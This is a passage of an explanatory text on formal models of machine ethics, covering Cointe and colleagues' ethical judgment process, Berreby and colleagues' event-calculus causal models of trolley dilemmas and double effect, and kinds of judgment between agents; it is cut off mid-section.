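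Dreier and Douglas Portmore make a more limited claim than the one Brown attacks. Portmore argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that any *plausible* theory can be consequentialised, and Dreier makes a similar claim about every plausible moral view, which S. A. Schroeder quotes in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*. They could dismiss the trading agent's ethics as implausible, or accept rankings that vary from person to person. However, *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) contends that the method also fails for Kantian ethics and Aristotle's virtue ethics, which are harder to dismiss as implausible.

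Even if the method works for every theory anyone holds, Brown raises the worry that the result may be only a replica of the original theory. Building a blue copy of a red house next door leaves the original red. He suggests that a consequentialiser could answer by treating "the good" as a technical term for whatever people ought to maximise. The original theory then counts as consequentialist, because it too implies that people ought to maximise something. But this gives up the independence of the good from the right that Rawls required of a teleological theory, because nobody could fill in the ranking without first knowing which acts are right.

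Premise 1 is the weak point for artificial agents, which may have to justify their decisions as well as make them. A ranking can place "the orphan steals and eats" above "the orphan starves" without recording why. The reason might be the orphan's own desire to eat, or a moral rule in favour of feeding the hungry. In the French models these are different cases. In the first, the agent acts immorally because its principle gives way to a strong desire. In the second, it has a moral reason on each side. An agent that stores its values, rules and desires separately can report which case occurred, but another agent that only saw the orphan leave with the apple could not tell.

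## How an agent judges its own options

To explain its choices, an agent needs a procedure that keeps its desires, morals and abilities separate until the last step. Cointe and colleagues proposed one in 2016, called the ethical judgment process. It starts from the state of the world and produces a set of rightful actions for the agent to choose from. *Multiagent Based Ethical Asset Management* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) compares this process with an ordinary BDI agent, which forms beliefs and desires and then selects an intention. The ethical judgment process adds moral and ethical steps before that selection.

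In symbols, the process has five parts:

`EJP = ⟨AP, EP, GP, RP, O⟩`

The first four are the awareness, evaluation, goodness and rightness processes. The last, O, is an *ontology*, a vocabulary that all the agents share. It holds the names of moral values, such as generosity, and the valuations a moral rule can assign, which may be words such as moral, amoral and immoral, or numbers on a scale. Two agents with the same ontology can still have different moral rules, and can even disagree about which actions are generous.

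### Four steps to a rightful action

**Awareness.** The agent first works out what situation it is in.

`AP = ⟨B, D, SA⟩`, with `SA : W → 2^(B ∪ D)`

W is the current state of the world, B the agent's beliefs and D its desires. 2^X means the set of all subsets of X, so the situation assessment function SA takes the state of the world and returns a set of beliefs and desires. In the Robin Hood program, Robin Hood believes that Paul is poor and Prince John is rich, and he desires to court Marian and to steal from anyone rich. A desire can also be for a state of affairs, such as Prince John's desire to be rich, by whatever means, while Friar Tuck desires not to be rich. The programmers entered these beliefs and desires by hand because they did not implement SA for this example.

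**Evaluation.** The agent then sorts its actions by what it wants and what it can do.

`EP = ⟨A, A_d, A_c, DE, CE⟩`, with `DE : 2^D × 2^A → 2^(A_d)` and `CE : 2^B × 2^A → 2^(A_c)`

Each action in the set A has conditions and consequences. The function DE uses the agent's desires to select the desirable actions, A_d, and the function CE uses its beliefs to select the feasible ones, A_c. For example, giving requires that the giver is not poor, so Robin Hood can give and Paul cannot. Giving makes the recipient rich and the giver poor. An action is desirable if the agent wants the action itself or one of its consequences. Prince John wants to be rich, so he finds it desirable that Robin Hood give him money.

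**Goodness.** This step applies the theory of the good.

`GP = ⟨VS, MR, A_m, ME⟩`, with `ME : 2^D × 2^B × 2^A × 2^VS × 2^MR → 2^(A_m)`

The function ME produces the set of moral actions, A_m, from the agent's beliefs, desires, actions, value supports (VS) and moral rules (MR). ME does not use the results of the evaluation step, so an action can be moral even if the agent neither wants to do it nor is able to. *Jugement éthique dans le processus de décision d'un agent BDI* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2017) gives saving the world as an example.

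A value support has the form ⟨⟨a, w⟩, v⟩, which means that doing action a in situation w supports the value v. The support for generosity by giving to any poor agent α is:

`⟨⟨give(α), {belief(poor(α))}⟩, generosity⟩`

One value can have several supports. Honesty may mean not telling people things one disbelieves, or it may mean correcting someone who believes something false, which rules out lying by omission. The formula for the first is `⟨⟨tell(α, φ), {belief(φ)}⟩, honesty⟩`, where φ is any statement. It is narrower than the verbal definition because it covers only telling someone something the agent believes. An agent that keeps quiet also avoids telling people things it disbelieves, but under the formula its silence does not count as support for honesty.

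A moral rule has the form ⟨w, ⟨a, v⟩, m⟩. In situation w, it gives the valuation m to the action a, to the value v, or to both together. "Killing a human is immoral" names an action and leaves the value blank, and "being honest with a liar is quite good" does the reverse:

`⟨{human(α)}, ⟨kill(α), _⟩, immoral⟩`

`⟨{liar(α)}, ⟨_, honesty⟩, quite good⟩`

The valuation "amoral" means that the agent's morals are indifferent to something. If the agent has no rule about something, the morality of that thing is unknown instead.

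The Robin Hood program puts the poverty condition in the moral rule, not in the value support. Giving to Paul counts as moral either way. But a gift to Prince John counts as generous in the program, though not moral, while under the value support above it would count as neither.

In their 2017 report, Boissier and colleagues count an action as moral if it satisfies at least one moral rule. A single action can satisfy one rule and break another, so the goodness step can classify it as both moral and immoral.

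**Rightness.** The last step applies the theory of the right.

`RP = ⟨P, ≻e, A_r, EE, J⟩`

`EE : 2^(A_d) × 2^(A_c) × 2^(A_m) × 2^P → 2^E`, where `E = A × P × {⊤, ⊥}`

`J : 2^E × 2^(≻e) → 2^(A_r)`

The agent knows a set of ethical principles, P, and ranks them in an order called its ethical preference, ≻e. The function EE evaluates each action against each principle and records the result as a triple, such as ⟨lie, double effect, ⊥⟩, where ⊤ means that the action passes and ⊥ that it fails. The judgment function J uses the triples and the ranking to determine the rightful actions, A_r.

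Each principle is a function that takes actions, beliefs, desires, moral rules and values, and returns ⊤ or ⊥. The description of each action lists its consequences, but the inputs do not specify which consequence the agent is aiming at or whether one consequence causes another.

An agent that chooses only from A_r always does something it judges ethical at that moment. Cointe and colleagues point out that it may later condemn the same action if its beliefs or ethics have changed.

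### The killer at the door

Cointe and colleagues illustrate the rightness step with an example that the writer Benjamin Constant raised against Kant's view of lying. A is hiding from C in B's house. C, who intends to kill A, asks B where A is and threatens to kill B as well if B does not cooperate. B knows where A is, and can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer.

B has two moral rules, to prevent murders and not to lie, and desires to avoid trouble with C. B also knows three principles. P1 and P2 are the simple ones that gave opposite answers about the apple, and P3 is the doctrine of double effect:

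- P1: if an action is possible and at least one moral rule or desire favours it, do it.
- P2: if at least one moral rule forbids an action, avoid it.
- P3: satisfy the doctrine of double effect.

Cointe and colleagues evaluate the options as follows.

| Action | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | ⊤ | ⊥ | ⊤ |
| Lie | ⊤ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| Refuse | ⊤ | ⊤ | ⊤ |

B prefers P3 to P2 and P2 to P1. The judgment function compares the actions *lexicographically*, the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Lying fails P3 and the other two actions pass, so the function eliminates lying. Telling the truth and refusing are tied, so the function compares them on P2, which only refusing passes. Refusing is therefore the rightful action, and the function doesn't use P1.

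The example illustrates the tie-break well but does not test the ranking, because refusing passes all three principles and would win under any order of preference. The ranking starts to matter when B has to answer, which is the case Kant addressed in his published reply to Constant. If the other entries in the table stay the same, telling the truth then beats lying on P3. B therefore gives A up to the killer, although Constant meant the story to show that B may lie.

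That result rests on the claim that telling the truth satisfies the doctrine of double effect. Cointe and colleagues do not argue for this claim, and whether it is true depends on what good B hopes to achieve. The doctrine requires that the good effect be impossible to achieve without the bad one. If B hopes only to be honest, telling the truth fails the doctrine because B could avoid lying by saying nothing, and because giving one honest answer is a poor reason to allow a death.

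B has a better case if it appeals to its own survival. Telling the truth is not bad in itself, and B does not want A to die. B survives because C spares it for cooperating, not because A dies. A truthful answer would have saved B even if A had already escaped through a back window. One life is at stake on each side, which is arguably proportionate. A lie might save both A and B, but B's rules class lying as bad in itself, so lying fails the first condition.

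This defence works only if B's two moral rules are treated differently. Lying breaks "don't lie" because of the kind of act it is. Telling the truth breaks "prevent murders", as its failure on P2 shows, yet it passes the condition that the act must not be bad in itself. That is consistent only if A's death counts as an effect of the act rather than part of it. Someone who described the act as handing a guest over to a murderer could reasonably enter ⊥ instead. The model cannot choose between these descriptions, so the modellers must have chosen the entry themselves.

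The entry for refusing under P2 is also open to question. C will kill B for refusing, so that choice also leads to a murder, and "prevent murders" makes no exception for B's own. In 2017 Cointe and colleagues removed this problem by changing B's first rule to say that it is immoral to put *others* in danger. They also stated that B will die in A's place if B refuses. They dropped double effect and kept only versions of P1 and P2, with P1 now ranked first. All three actions pass P1 and only refusing passes P2, so the model still chooses refusing. But telling the truth and lying now have identical entries, so the model could not choose between them if B had to answer.

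### Robin Hood's eleven options

The Robin Hood program runs all the steps after awareness. Robin Hood has eleven options. He can give to Paul, Little John, Marian, Prince John or Peter, steal from any of them except Paul, court Marian, or wait. Paul is the only poor agent, and Marian is unmarried.

Robin Hood ranks six principles, all based on whether an action is possible, desired and moral. All six require the action to be possible. Cointe and colleagues call the set naive and print code only for the first principle. The 2017 report by Boissier and colleagues describes the other five in words. The table lists the principles in order of preference.

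| Principle | Further conditions | Options that pass |
|---|---|---|
| perfAct | Moral and desired; neither immoral nor undesirable | None |
| dutNR | Moral but undesired; not immoral | Give to Paul |
| desNR | Desired; not immoral | Steal from Prince John, steal from Peter, court Marian |
| dutFst | Moral; not immoral | Give to Paul |
| nR | Neither immoral nor undesirable | All eleven |
| desFst | Desired | Steal from Prince John, steal from Peter, court Marian |

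Giving to Paul is the only option that a moral rule favours, but Robin Hood does not desire it; he desires three other options. No option therefore passes perfAct, and the judgment moves down to dutNR. Only giving to Paul passes dutNR, so it is rightful. Boissier and colleagues explain the ranking as a preference for the perfect act, then for having no regrets about morals or desires, and then for simply satisfying morals.

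The report defines desFst as covering possible actions that are "not undesirable". By that definition all eleven options should pass desFst, because they all pass nR, which has the same requirement. But in the report's results only the three desired actions pass, so the table above uses "desired".

The other difficulty is the word "undesired" in dutNR. It cannot mean that Robin Hood is averse to the action, since giving to Paul also passes nR. If it means only that he has no desire for the action, dutFst is redundant, because any moral action that passes it also passes a higher-ranked test, either perfAct if he desires the action or dutNR if he doesn't. The remark about regrets suggests a third reading, on which a duty passes dutNR if the agent is not averse to it. dutFst would then not be redundant, because it would cover duties the agent is averse to.

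The example can't show which reading is correct because none of its eleven options is immoral or undesirable. As a result, dutNR and dutFst pick out the same action, and desNR and desFst pick out the same three. A harder test would include a desired action that a moral rule forbids, such as courting Marian if she were married and Robin Hood disapproved of courting a married woman.

A small change also produces a tie that the ranking cannot break. If Robin Hood stops believing that Paul is poor, no option is moral. The highest-ranked principle that any option passes is then desNR, and stealing from Prince John, stealing from Peter and courting Marian all pass it. These three options also have the same results on every other principle, so the model returns all three as rightful and provides no way to choose among them.

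### What the printed code returns

The text of the 2016 paper describes a lexicographic comparison, but the printed code for the judgment function uses two simpler rules. Under `existBetter`, the support that an action gets from a principle is beaten if any action at all passes a principle that the agent ranks higher. Under `ethicalJudgment`, an action is rightful if it passes some principle and nothing beats that support. The program therefore finds the highest-ranked principle that any option passes and returns every option that passes it, without comparing those options on the lower principles.

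The code printed by Cointe and colleagues leaves out the tie-breaking rule. This makes no difference for Robin Hood, because only one option passes dutNR. It does make a difference for B, because telling the truth and refusing to answer both pass P3, the top principle, and the code classes both as rightful. Cointe and colleagues mention this outcome as the dilemma that arises without the rule. An agent that chose at random between the two options would tell the killer where A is half the time, and an agent that used the same code to judge B would find nothing wrong with that answer.

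The 2017 article prints a revised rule, written in Jason, in which `existBetter` also requires the rival action to fail the lower-ranked principle. The text again describes a lexicographic order, but the change moves the code further from it. On B's original table, lying and every possible rival pass P1, so no rival meets the new condition. Nothing beats the support that lying gets from P1, and lying becomes rightful together with the other two. For Robin Hood, all eleven options pass nR, so all eleven become rightful, including waiting and stealing from Marian.

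| Case | Lexicographic order, as in the text | Code printed in 2016 | Code printed in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, 2016 table | Refuse | Tell the truth, refuse | All three |
| B, 2017 table | Refuse | All three | All three |
| Robin Hood | Give to Paul | Give to Paul | All eleven |

An easy repair is to say that one action beats another if it passes some principle that the other fails and the two have the same results on every higher-ranked principle. This requires the agent to rank every principle against every other. In 2016 Cointe and colleagues allowed a partial order, in which an agent may leave two principles unranked relative to each other, but their 2017 definition requires a total order, as does the 2018 report by Boissier and colleagues.

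The 2016 program also has trouble with actions that satisfy one moral rule and break another, as B's truthful answer does. It marks an action as immoral by putting a minus sign in front of the statement that the action is moral. In answer set programming, the solver rejects any set of facts that contains the same statement with and without a minus sign. Encoding B's answer this way would leave the solver with no solution, and so no verdict on any action. The 2017 version avoids the problem by storing "moral" and "immoral" as separate entries, which lets its trading agents class a trade in nuclear shares as both.

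These faults are in short demonstration programs and don't invalidate the definitions. But they weaken one argument for explicit ethics, which is that people can inspect it. B's values, rules and principles are all visible, yet a reader who checked every one would wrongly expect B to refuse. B behaves differently because of a few lines of general code that contain no moral terms.

### Single actions and yes-or-no verdicts

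Cointe and colleagues simplified the model by restricting it to single, immediate actions, so it leaves out how one action affects later choices. In the Robin Hood program, the gift makes Paul rich and Robin Hood poor. If someone entered these consequences as new beliefs and ran the program again, Robin Hood would desire to steal from Paul, because he desires to steal from anyone rich. The printed moral rules would not forbid the theft, since Paul is no longer poor, and Robin Hood could not do anything more generous, because a poor agent cannot give. He would therefore judge stealing from Paul to be as rightful as courting Marian.

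Boissier and colleagues describe a similar problem of timing in their 2018 report. If Little John robs a rich agent and so becomes rich, Robin Hood should not treat him as rich straight away, because Little John is about to give the money to the poor. A judge needs some idea of the plan to see this. The 2017 article takes a small step towards plans by allowing an action to be desirable because it makes another desired action possible. Stojanovski goes further in *Un modèle éthique pour les MDP multi-agents*, starting from Markov decision processes, a mathematical framework for series of choices whose results are uncertain. Stojanovski rates logic-based models, including the 2016 one, as strong on values and moral theories but weak on decisions of this kind. Stojanovski instead proposes evaluating a whole course of behaviour by each moral value and then combining the evaluations into a decision.

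The model's moral rules can use a graded scale, but Cointe and colleagues acknowledge that it treats desires, abilities and rightfulness as all or nothing. A principle that forbids immoral actions rules out a white lie and a murder equally. An agent that has to do one or the other can tell them apart only if its programmer has supplied another principle that one satisfies and the other violates.

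The 2018 report offers partial remedies. It orders the moral valuations from immoral through amoral to moral, and lets a judge set a threshold that an action must reach under a given rule. It also computes what share of an agent's past actions conformed to an ethics, weighting some actions more than others. These additions help a judge assess a record of conduct, but they don't measure how far a single option falls short of being rightful, the extension that Cointe and colleagues had said they wanted. The rightness step still uses only ⊤ and ⊥.

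The principles remained the least developed part. In 2016 Cointe and colleagues wrote that principles needed more precise definitions to capture philosophers' theories, and in the project's description two years later they were still abstract functions that someone would have to fill in. Filling them in is easy for Robin Hood's six principles, which only check whether an action belongs to certain sets. Double effect also requires the agent to know what it intends and which effects are means to others. In 2017 Cointe and colleagues suggested adding causal reasoning to the model and cited Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, who had begun to write such reasoning as logic programs.

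## Principles that need causes and consequences

A program can apply double effect only if it has information about what causes what. A list of which actions are moral, desired and possible is not enough. In the two trolley dilemmas, for example, Robin Hood's six principles would not distinguish switching the train to the side track from pushing an onlooker off the footbridge. Both actions are possible, the agent desires neither, and each follows a moral rule to save lives but breaks one against killing. People in experiments tend to accept the switch and reject the push. Double effect can explain this because the onlooker's death is the means of saving the five workmen on the main track, whereas the switch would save them just as well if the side track were empty.

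The ethical judgment process has no such information, so its modellers had to fill in the entries for double effect by hand. An earlier program also lacked this information. In 2007 Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya wrote both trolley cases as logic programs, with a rule against intentional killing. They labelled the death as intentional in the footbridge code and unintentional in the switch code. In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (2015), Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia objected that the programmer had done the moral reasoning in advance and would have to do it again for every new case. They wanted a program that could take a description of the scene with no moral terms in it and work out whether a harm was a means to an end.

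### Simulating an action and tracing its effects

Two years later they extended the approach to other principles. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, divided the assessment of an action among four models:

`F = ⟨A, C, G, R⟩`

The action model, A, simulates what happens after the action. The causal model, C, traces which events led to which. The model of the good, G, classifies events as good or bad, and the model of the right, R, classifies actions as permissible or impermissible under each principle. Since A and C have no moral content, a programmer can replace the theory of the good or the right and keep the same description of the world.

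The action model uses the *event calculus*, a logic for reasoning about change that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. It represents the world with *fluents*, which are facts that can change over time, such as the train being on section 2 of the main track. Every event has preconditions, which are the fluents that must hold for it to happen, and effects, which are the fluents it starts or ends. Time moves in whole steps, and most fluents persist until an event ends them. Berreby and her co-authors added *automatic events*, such as the train rolling on to the next section, which happen as soon as their preconditions hold. Besides its preconditions, an action needs an agent to perform it.

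The causal model then applies two definitions:

- An event causes a fluent if the event occurs, the fluent is one of its effects, and the fluent holds at the next step.
- A fluent causes an event if the fluent is one of its preconditions, the fluent holds, and the event occurs.

Links of these two kinds form chains. The definitions avoid a well-known problem with the simpler test of whether the outcome would have happened anyway. Suppose Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock, and Billy would have thrown his own rock if she had not. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so by the simpler test she did not cause it to break. In the event calculus she did, because the chain runs from her throw to the shattering, and Billy never threw.

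Prevention needs a separate definition because it concerns something that did not happen. In the 2015 version, one event prevents another if it removes a precondition on the causal path to the other event, all the other preconditions are in place, and the other event never occurs. Because the other preconditions must be in place, an agent cannot take credit for preventing a collision on an empty road.

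### The switch and the footbridge

In the 2015 encoding, the train starts on section 0 of the main track, and the five workmen are on section 4. One person is on section 3 of the side track, and the onlooker is on the bridge. The encoding treats being alive as a right and any event that ends a right as undesirable. The crash event kills whoever is on the track and stops the train.

If the agent throws the switch, the train runs along the side track and hits the person there at step 4. The solver derives that the switch prevented the crash into the workmen. The published trace has the train on both tracks at step 1, until a priority rule discards its next move on the main track. If the agent instead pushes the onlooker onto section 2, the train hits him at step 2 and stops. The solver then derives that the crash into the onlooker prevented the crash into the workmen.

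The verdict then follows from a rule for double effect:

`A causes E1, E1 prevents E2, E1 and E2 are undesirable → A is impermissible`

The push matches this rule, with the onlooker's crash as E1 and the workmen's as E2. The switch does not match it, because the death on the side track prevents nothing. Three similar rules cover the other ways of using a bad effect to reach a good one, such as causing harm in order to cause a benefit. Both actions meet the remaining conditions. Neither is undesirable in itself, since the push only changes where the onlooker is, and in each case one person dies and five are saved. When Berreby and colleagues swapped the numbers of people on the two tracks, the switch became impermissible too.

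The 2017 framework encodes eight principles, listed below. The verdicts for double effect come from the 2015 program. The other verdicts follow from the 2017 definitions if doing nothing counts as an option and preventing a death counts as a good consequence.

| Principle | An action is impermissible if | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purely detrimental acts | It has bad consequences and no good ones | Permitted | Permitted |
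| Least bad consequence | Its worst consequence is worse than another option's worst | Permitted | Permitted |
| Benefits and costs | Its bad consequences outweigh its good ones | Permitted | Permitted |
| Act utilitarianism | Another option has better consequences overall | Permitted | Permitted |
| Rule utilitarianism | It falls under a rule whose instances together do more harm than good | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |
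| Code of conduct | It causes something the code prohibits, here killing | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Kant's end in itself | It causes an event that involves people and is not its aim | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Double effect | It is bad in itself, uses a bad effect as a means, or does more harm than good | Permitted | Forbidden |

The assumption about prevention matters because the 2017 rules, as printed, count only what an action causes. Applied literally, they would yield one death and no benefit in either case, so double effect would forbid pulling the switch as disproportionate. To handle the trolley cases, a program therefore also needs the 2015 prevention rules.

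The Kantian rule is a poor match for Kant's formula, which forbids treating people merely as means. The rule instead forbids any effect on people that the agent is not aiming at. A side effect is therefore enough to rule out flipping the switch, but an agent whose declared aim was to kill the onlooker would satisfy the rule.

### Changing the theory of the good

Berreby and colleagues tested all eight principles on a medical case. A doctor has three experimental treatments for a disease and simulates giving each to 100 patients. Under the gamma treatment, 30 of the 50 patients who recover do so only because they receive organs from the 30 who die.

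To compare consequences, the program multiplies the number of people an event affects by a weight for their group and a weight for the value or right at stake. It adds up the good results and subtracts the bad. In this case all the weights are 1. The doctor can use either of two theories of the good. One is based on helpfulness, so a cure is good, a death is bad and no change is neutral. The other is based on the right to life, so any event that involves people is good if it does not violate that right.

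| Treatment | Cured | Died | Unchanged | Total by helpfulness | Total by right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Act utilitarianism permits only gamma under the first theory. Under the second, it permits only alpha, even though alpha cures the fewest people, because that theory counts each of alpha's 65 unchanged patients as a good result. Double effect forbids gamma under both theories because of the organs. It forbids alpha under the first theory, where alpha does more harm than good, and permits it under the second.

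The framework also separates the good from the right in a way closer to how philosophers do. It treats a ban on killing as part of the right, whereas Cointe and colleagues treat it as part of the good. The program can apply the ban without a theory of the good, using only the causal trace to determine whether the action leads to a killing.

### What the programmer still decides

In both papers, Berreby and her co-authors aim to have the program do the moral reasoning instead of the programmer. They partly succeed, since the programmer never states in the trolley code that the push uses the onlooker as a means. But the result depends on how the programmer divides the scene into events.

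In the code, a single crash event both stops the train and kills the onlooker. A programmer could reasonably split it into a collision, which stops the train, and a death, which the collision causes. The collision would then save the workmen without violating a right, and the death, which does violate one, would play no part in saving them. Since no undesirable event would be a means to anything, double effect would permit the push. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. The agent needs the onlooker's body on the track but arguably does not need him to die. The programmer could restore the original verdict by adding a right not to be struck by a train, but that would be a moral decision.

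In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) set out to locate decisions of this kind. Their formal model draws on the double effect rules of 2015 and on Cointe and colleagues' approach to judging decisions. It describes a situation and the decisions open to a machine, then computes whether each decision is acceptable under utilitarian ethics, deontological ethics and double effect, and explains why. In their main example, a dilemma about a drone, the three frameworks give conflicting judgments.

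Their model relies on assumptions that cannot be derived by calculation, including that every life has equal value and that an agent never wishes for a bad outcome. They adopt the second because the model does not represent intentions. The 2015 program instead counts an event as intended exactly when the agent uses it as a means. Neither approach can identify an agent that diverts the train because it wants the person on the side track dead. That death is not a means of saving the workmen, so diverting the train is permitted whatever the agent's motive.

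Bonnemains and colleagues also criticise the 2015 program for measuring proportionality only by the number of lives. The group and value weights of 2017 partly address this, although a person still has to choose them. Their more basic complaint is that the ethical judgment process does not specify how to determine whether an action is right, fair or moral, and does not examine the action's impact on the world.

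They also cite an experiment by Malle and colleagues in which people judged the same behaviour in a trolley dilemma differently depending on whether the actor was a human, a humanoid robot or a machine-like robot. This complicates the use of human intuitions as a test. Berreby and her co-authors had counted it in their program's favour that its verdicts matched people's responses to the switch and the push. That test covers only two cases, and the match may not show which standard people would want a machine to meet.

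### Omissions and other agents' choices

The early versions assess one action by one agent, which is too narrow for most judgments of others. *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) extended the action model to plans with several actions and omissions. An agent omits an action when it could have performed it but did not. The trading agent that kept its EDF shares throughout therefore omitted both buying and selling. A trader with money but no EDF shares could have omitted only buying.

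For tracing causes, an omission has the opposite effects of the omitted action. If a programmer applied this rule to the 2015 trolley code, an agent that did nothing would, oddly, cause five deaths when it could have thrown the switch but none when it could have pushed the onlooker. Throwing the switch takes the train off the main track, so not throwing it keeps the train there and causes the five deaths. Pushing the onlooker only puts him on the track, so not pushing him keeps him off it, and no causal chain links his staying off the track to the workmen's deaths.

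The 2018 model also distinguishes automatic events, which an agent can *cause* or *prevent*, from other agents' choices, which it can only *enable* or *exclude*. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John has enabled Pat's action and Pat has caused the harm.

This closely resembles the case of the killer at the door. If B tells C where A is hiding, B enables the murder and C causes it. Legal philosophers disagree about whether B's answer also causes the death, and double effect counts the death as a bad effect of the answer only if it does. Michael Moore, like H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, holds that someone who merely enables another person's wrong does not cause the resulting harm. John Gardner holds that complicity in a wrong is a cause of it. Berreby and colleagues give an extra rule that turns the first position into the second, under which an act that enables someone's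 choice also causes whatever that choice causes. With that rule, B's answer causes A's death, and the program has to weigh the death against B's survival.

Once the program has found a causal link, it can test the link by simulating other choices the agents could have made. The 2018 paper defines four tests:

- *Counterfactual validity*: the outcome would not have happened if the agent had chosen otherwise and the other choices had stayed the same as far as possible.
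- *Cruciality*: no other available course of action would have led to the outcome.
- *Extrinsic necessity*: the outcome would have happened whatever anyone did instead.
- *Elicited necessity*: after the agent's choice, nobody could have stopped the outcome.

In the paper's example, Paul finds an injured driver, gives first aid, moves him to safety and calls for help, and the driver recovers fully. If Paul had not called, the driver would have recovered only partly, so the call passes the test of counterfactual validity. But the call was not crucial, because without it Paul could still have helped the driver to a full recovery through muscle rehabilitation. Without first aid, the driver would have died whatever Paul did next. Berreby and colleagues intend such distinctions to inform judgments of responsibility, but do not derive a degree of blame from them.

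Work on the causal model continued in 2021, when Bourgne, Sarmiento and Ganascia presented the ACE modular framework, which handles multiple actions, concurrency and omission. Concurrency matters for any group of agents because they can act at the same time. The 2015 calculus has only one action, at the start, and at most one automatic event at each step. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) concerns *actual causation*, or what caused a particular outcome, as opposed to what tends to cause outcomes of that type. It presents an implementation in answer set programming that is sound, meaning that it derives only causal claims that satisfy the definition, and complete, meaning that it derives all of them. These guarantees apply only to the program, so people can still dispute the definition.

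### Judging someone else's action

A judge that uses a causal model can apply double effect to a stranger without knowing the stranger's values or desires. If it observes the push and has a description of the tracks, it can derive that the onlooker's death was a means, and it can give the chain of events as its reason. In the 2016 process, someone would have to supply that verdict for the judge.

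The 2016 process is better at deciding between principles. Berreby and her co-authors compute what each principle permits but don't specify what the agent does when principles conflict, as they do over the doctor's treatments. The two approaches fit together fairly easily, because the causal program's verdicts could fill the table of passes and fails that the judgment function requires. Suppose a judge ranks double effect first and act utilitarianism second. If helpfulness is the good, only beta passes double effect, so it is the rightful choice. If the right to life is the good, alpha and beta both pass, and act utilitarianism breaks the tie in favour of alpha.

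The causal models also lack a separate record of the judged agent's beliefs. In the 2016 process, by contrast, Robin Hood can adopt Little John's beliefs before judging his gift. The trolley program has a single description of the world, so it would judge an agent that knew someone was on the side track the same as one that had good reason to think the track was empty.

If fifty agents sell EDF shares in the same minute and the price collapses, it might have collapsed even if any one of them had not sold. An outcome with more causes than it needs is *overdetermined*. In 2018 Berreby and colleagues left such outcomes to future work, along with uncertainty about causes and the responsibility of coalitions. They also named intention as a gap in all three papers.

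Other researchers were already using a language that can express intention. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) uses the deontic cognitive event calculus, which is also built on the event calculus. As *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018) explains, this language adds operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do. A programmer can therefore state separately that the agent must not intend the bad effect, without inferring this condition from the chain of events. An agent can check the condition against its own stored intentions, but a judge that saw only another agent throw the switch would first have to find out what that agent intended.

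## What the judge knows about the agent it judges

An agent that sees another agent act usually has little evidence of what the other believed, wanted or valued. In the 2016 model of Cointe and colleagues, it can still judge the action by running the ethical judgment process it uses for its own choices and checking whether the action is moral or rightful by that process. In a 2017 article on BDI agents, Cointe and colleagues explain that the judge replaces its own mental states with the other agent's as far as it can, and keeps its own where it has no information about the other's.

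The judge can replace three bodies of its own knowledge with the other agent's: the view of the situation (beliefs and desires), the theory of the good and the theory of the right. It might learn these from the other agent, infer them, or already have them because all the agents share them. Cointe and colleagues do not address how the judge gets this knowledge, so their definitions cover only what it can do with it.

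### From blind to fully informed judgment

In *blind judgment*, the judge knows nothing about the other agent except its actions and evaluates them using the judge's own beliefs, desires, rules and principles. This can happen when the two agents cannot or will not communicate.

*Partially informed judgment* has three forms. In the situation-aware form, the judge knows the other agent's beliefs, desires and available actions, and applies its own ethics to them. The available actions matter because a theory of the right compares an action with the alternatives. Cointe and colleagues point out that the starving orphan's theft is no longer right if the orphan can get the apple honestly. A blind judge that wrongly assumes that a nearby charity is handing out food will condemn the theft, while a situation-aware judge with the same ethics may accept it.

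If the judge knows the other agent's theory of the good, it can check whether that agent's values and rules agree with its own, or at least do not contradict them. It can also work out whether the action was moral from the other agent's point of view. To do this, it needs the other agent's list of actions, because moral rules can name specific actions. For example, a judge cannot use a rule about prescribing drugs if it has only its own list of actions and prescribing is not on it.

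If the judge knows the other agent's theory of the right, it can compute the rightful actions twice, once with its own principles and once with the other agent's. If the results match, the two theories agree in this context, though this may be weak evidence of wider agreement. With the killer at the door, for example, refusing to answer is the rightful action under any ranking of B's three principles, so the comparison would not reveal a difference in ranking.

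In *fully informed judgment*, the judge uses the other agent's beliefs, desires, values, rules and principles.

| Kind | Beliefs and desires | Values and moral rules | Principles and ranking | Question the verdict answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Judge's | Judge's | Judge's | Does the judge's ethics select this action, given the judge's view of the situation? |
| Situation-aware | Judged agent's | Judge's | Judge's | Does the judge's ethics select it, given what the other agent believed and wanted? |
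| Theory-of-good-aware | Either's | Judged agent's | Judge's | Is the action moral by the other agent's values and rules? |
| Theory-of-right-aware | Either's | Either's | Judged agent's | Do the two agents' principles select the same actions? |
| Fully informed | Judged agent's | Judged agent's | Judged agent's | Did the agent follow its own ethics? |

For verdicts on rightfulness, one formula covers the whole table:

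`α ∈ A_r(CK_x, GK_y, RK_z)`

Here α is the observed action, CK the view of the situation, GK the theory of the good and RK the theory of the right. Each of x, y and z stands for either the judge or the judged agent, which gives eight combinations. Blind, situation-aware and fully informed judgment are one combination each. Two combinations count as judgment that knows the judged agent's theory of the good. Three rather than four count as judgment that knows its theory of the right, because Cointe and colleagues classify the case where all three come from the judged agent as fully informed.

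A judge assesses conduct by its own standard when blind and by the acting agent's standard when fully informed. The kinds of verdict therefore answer different questions, not the same question with increasing accuracy.

### Little John's gift to Peter

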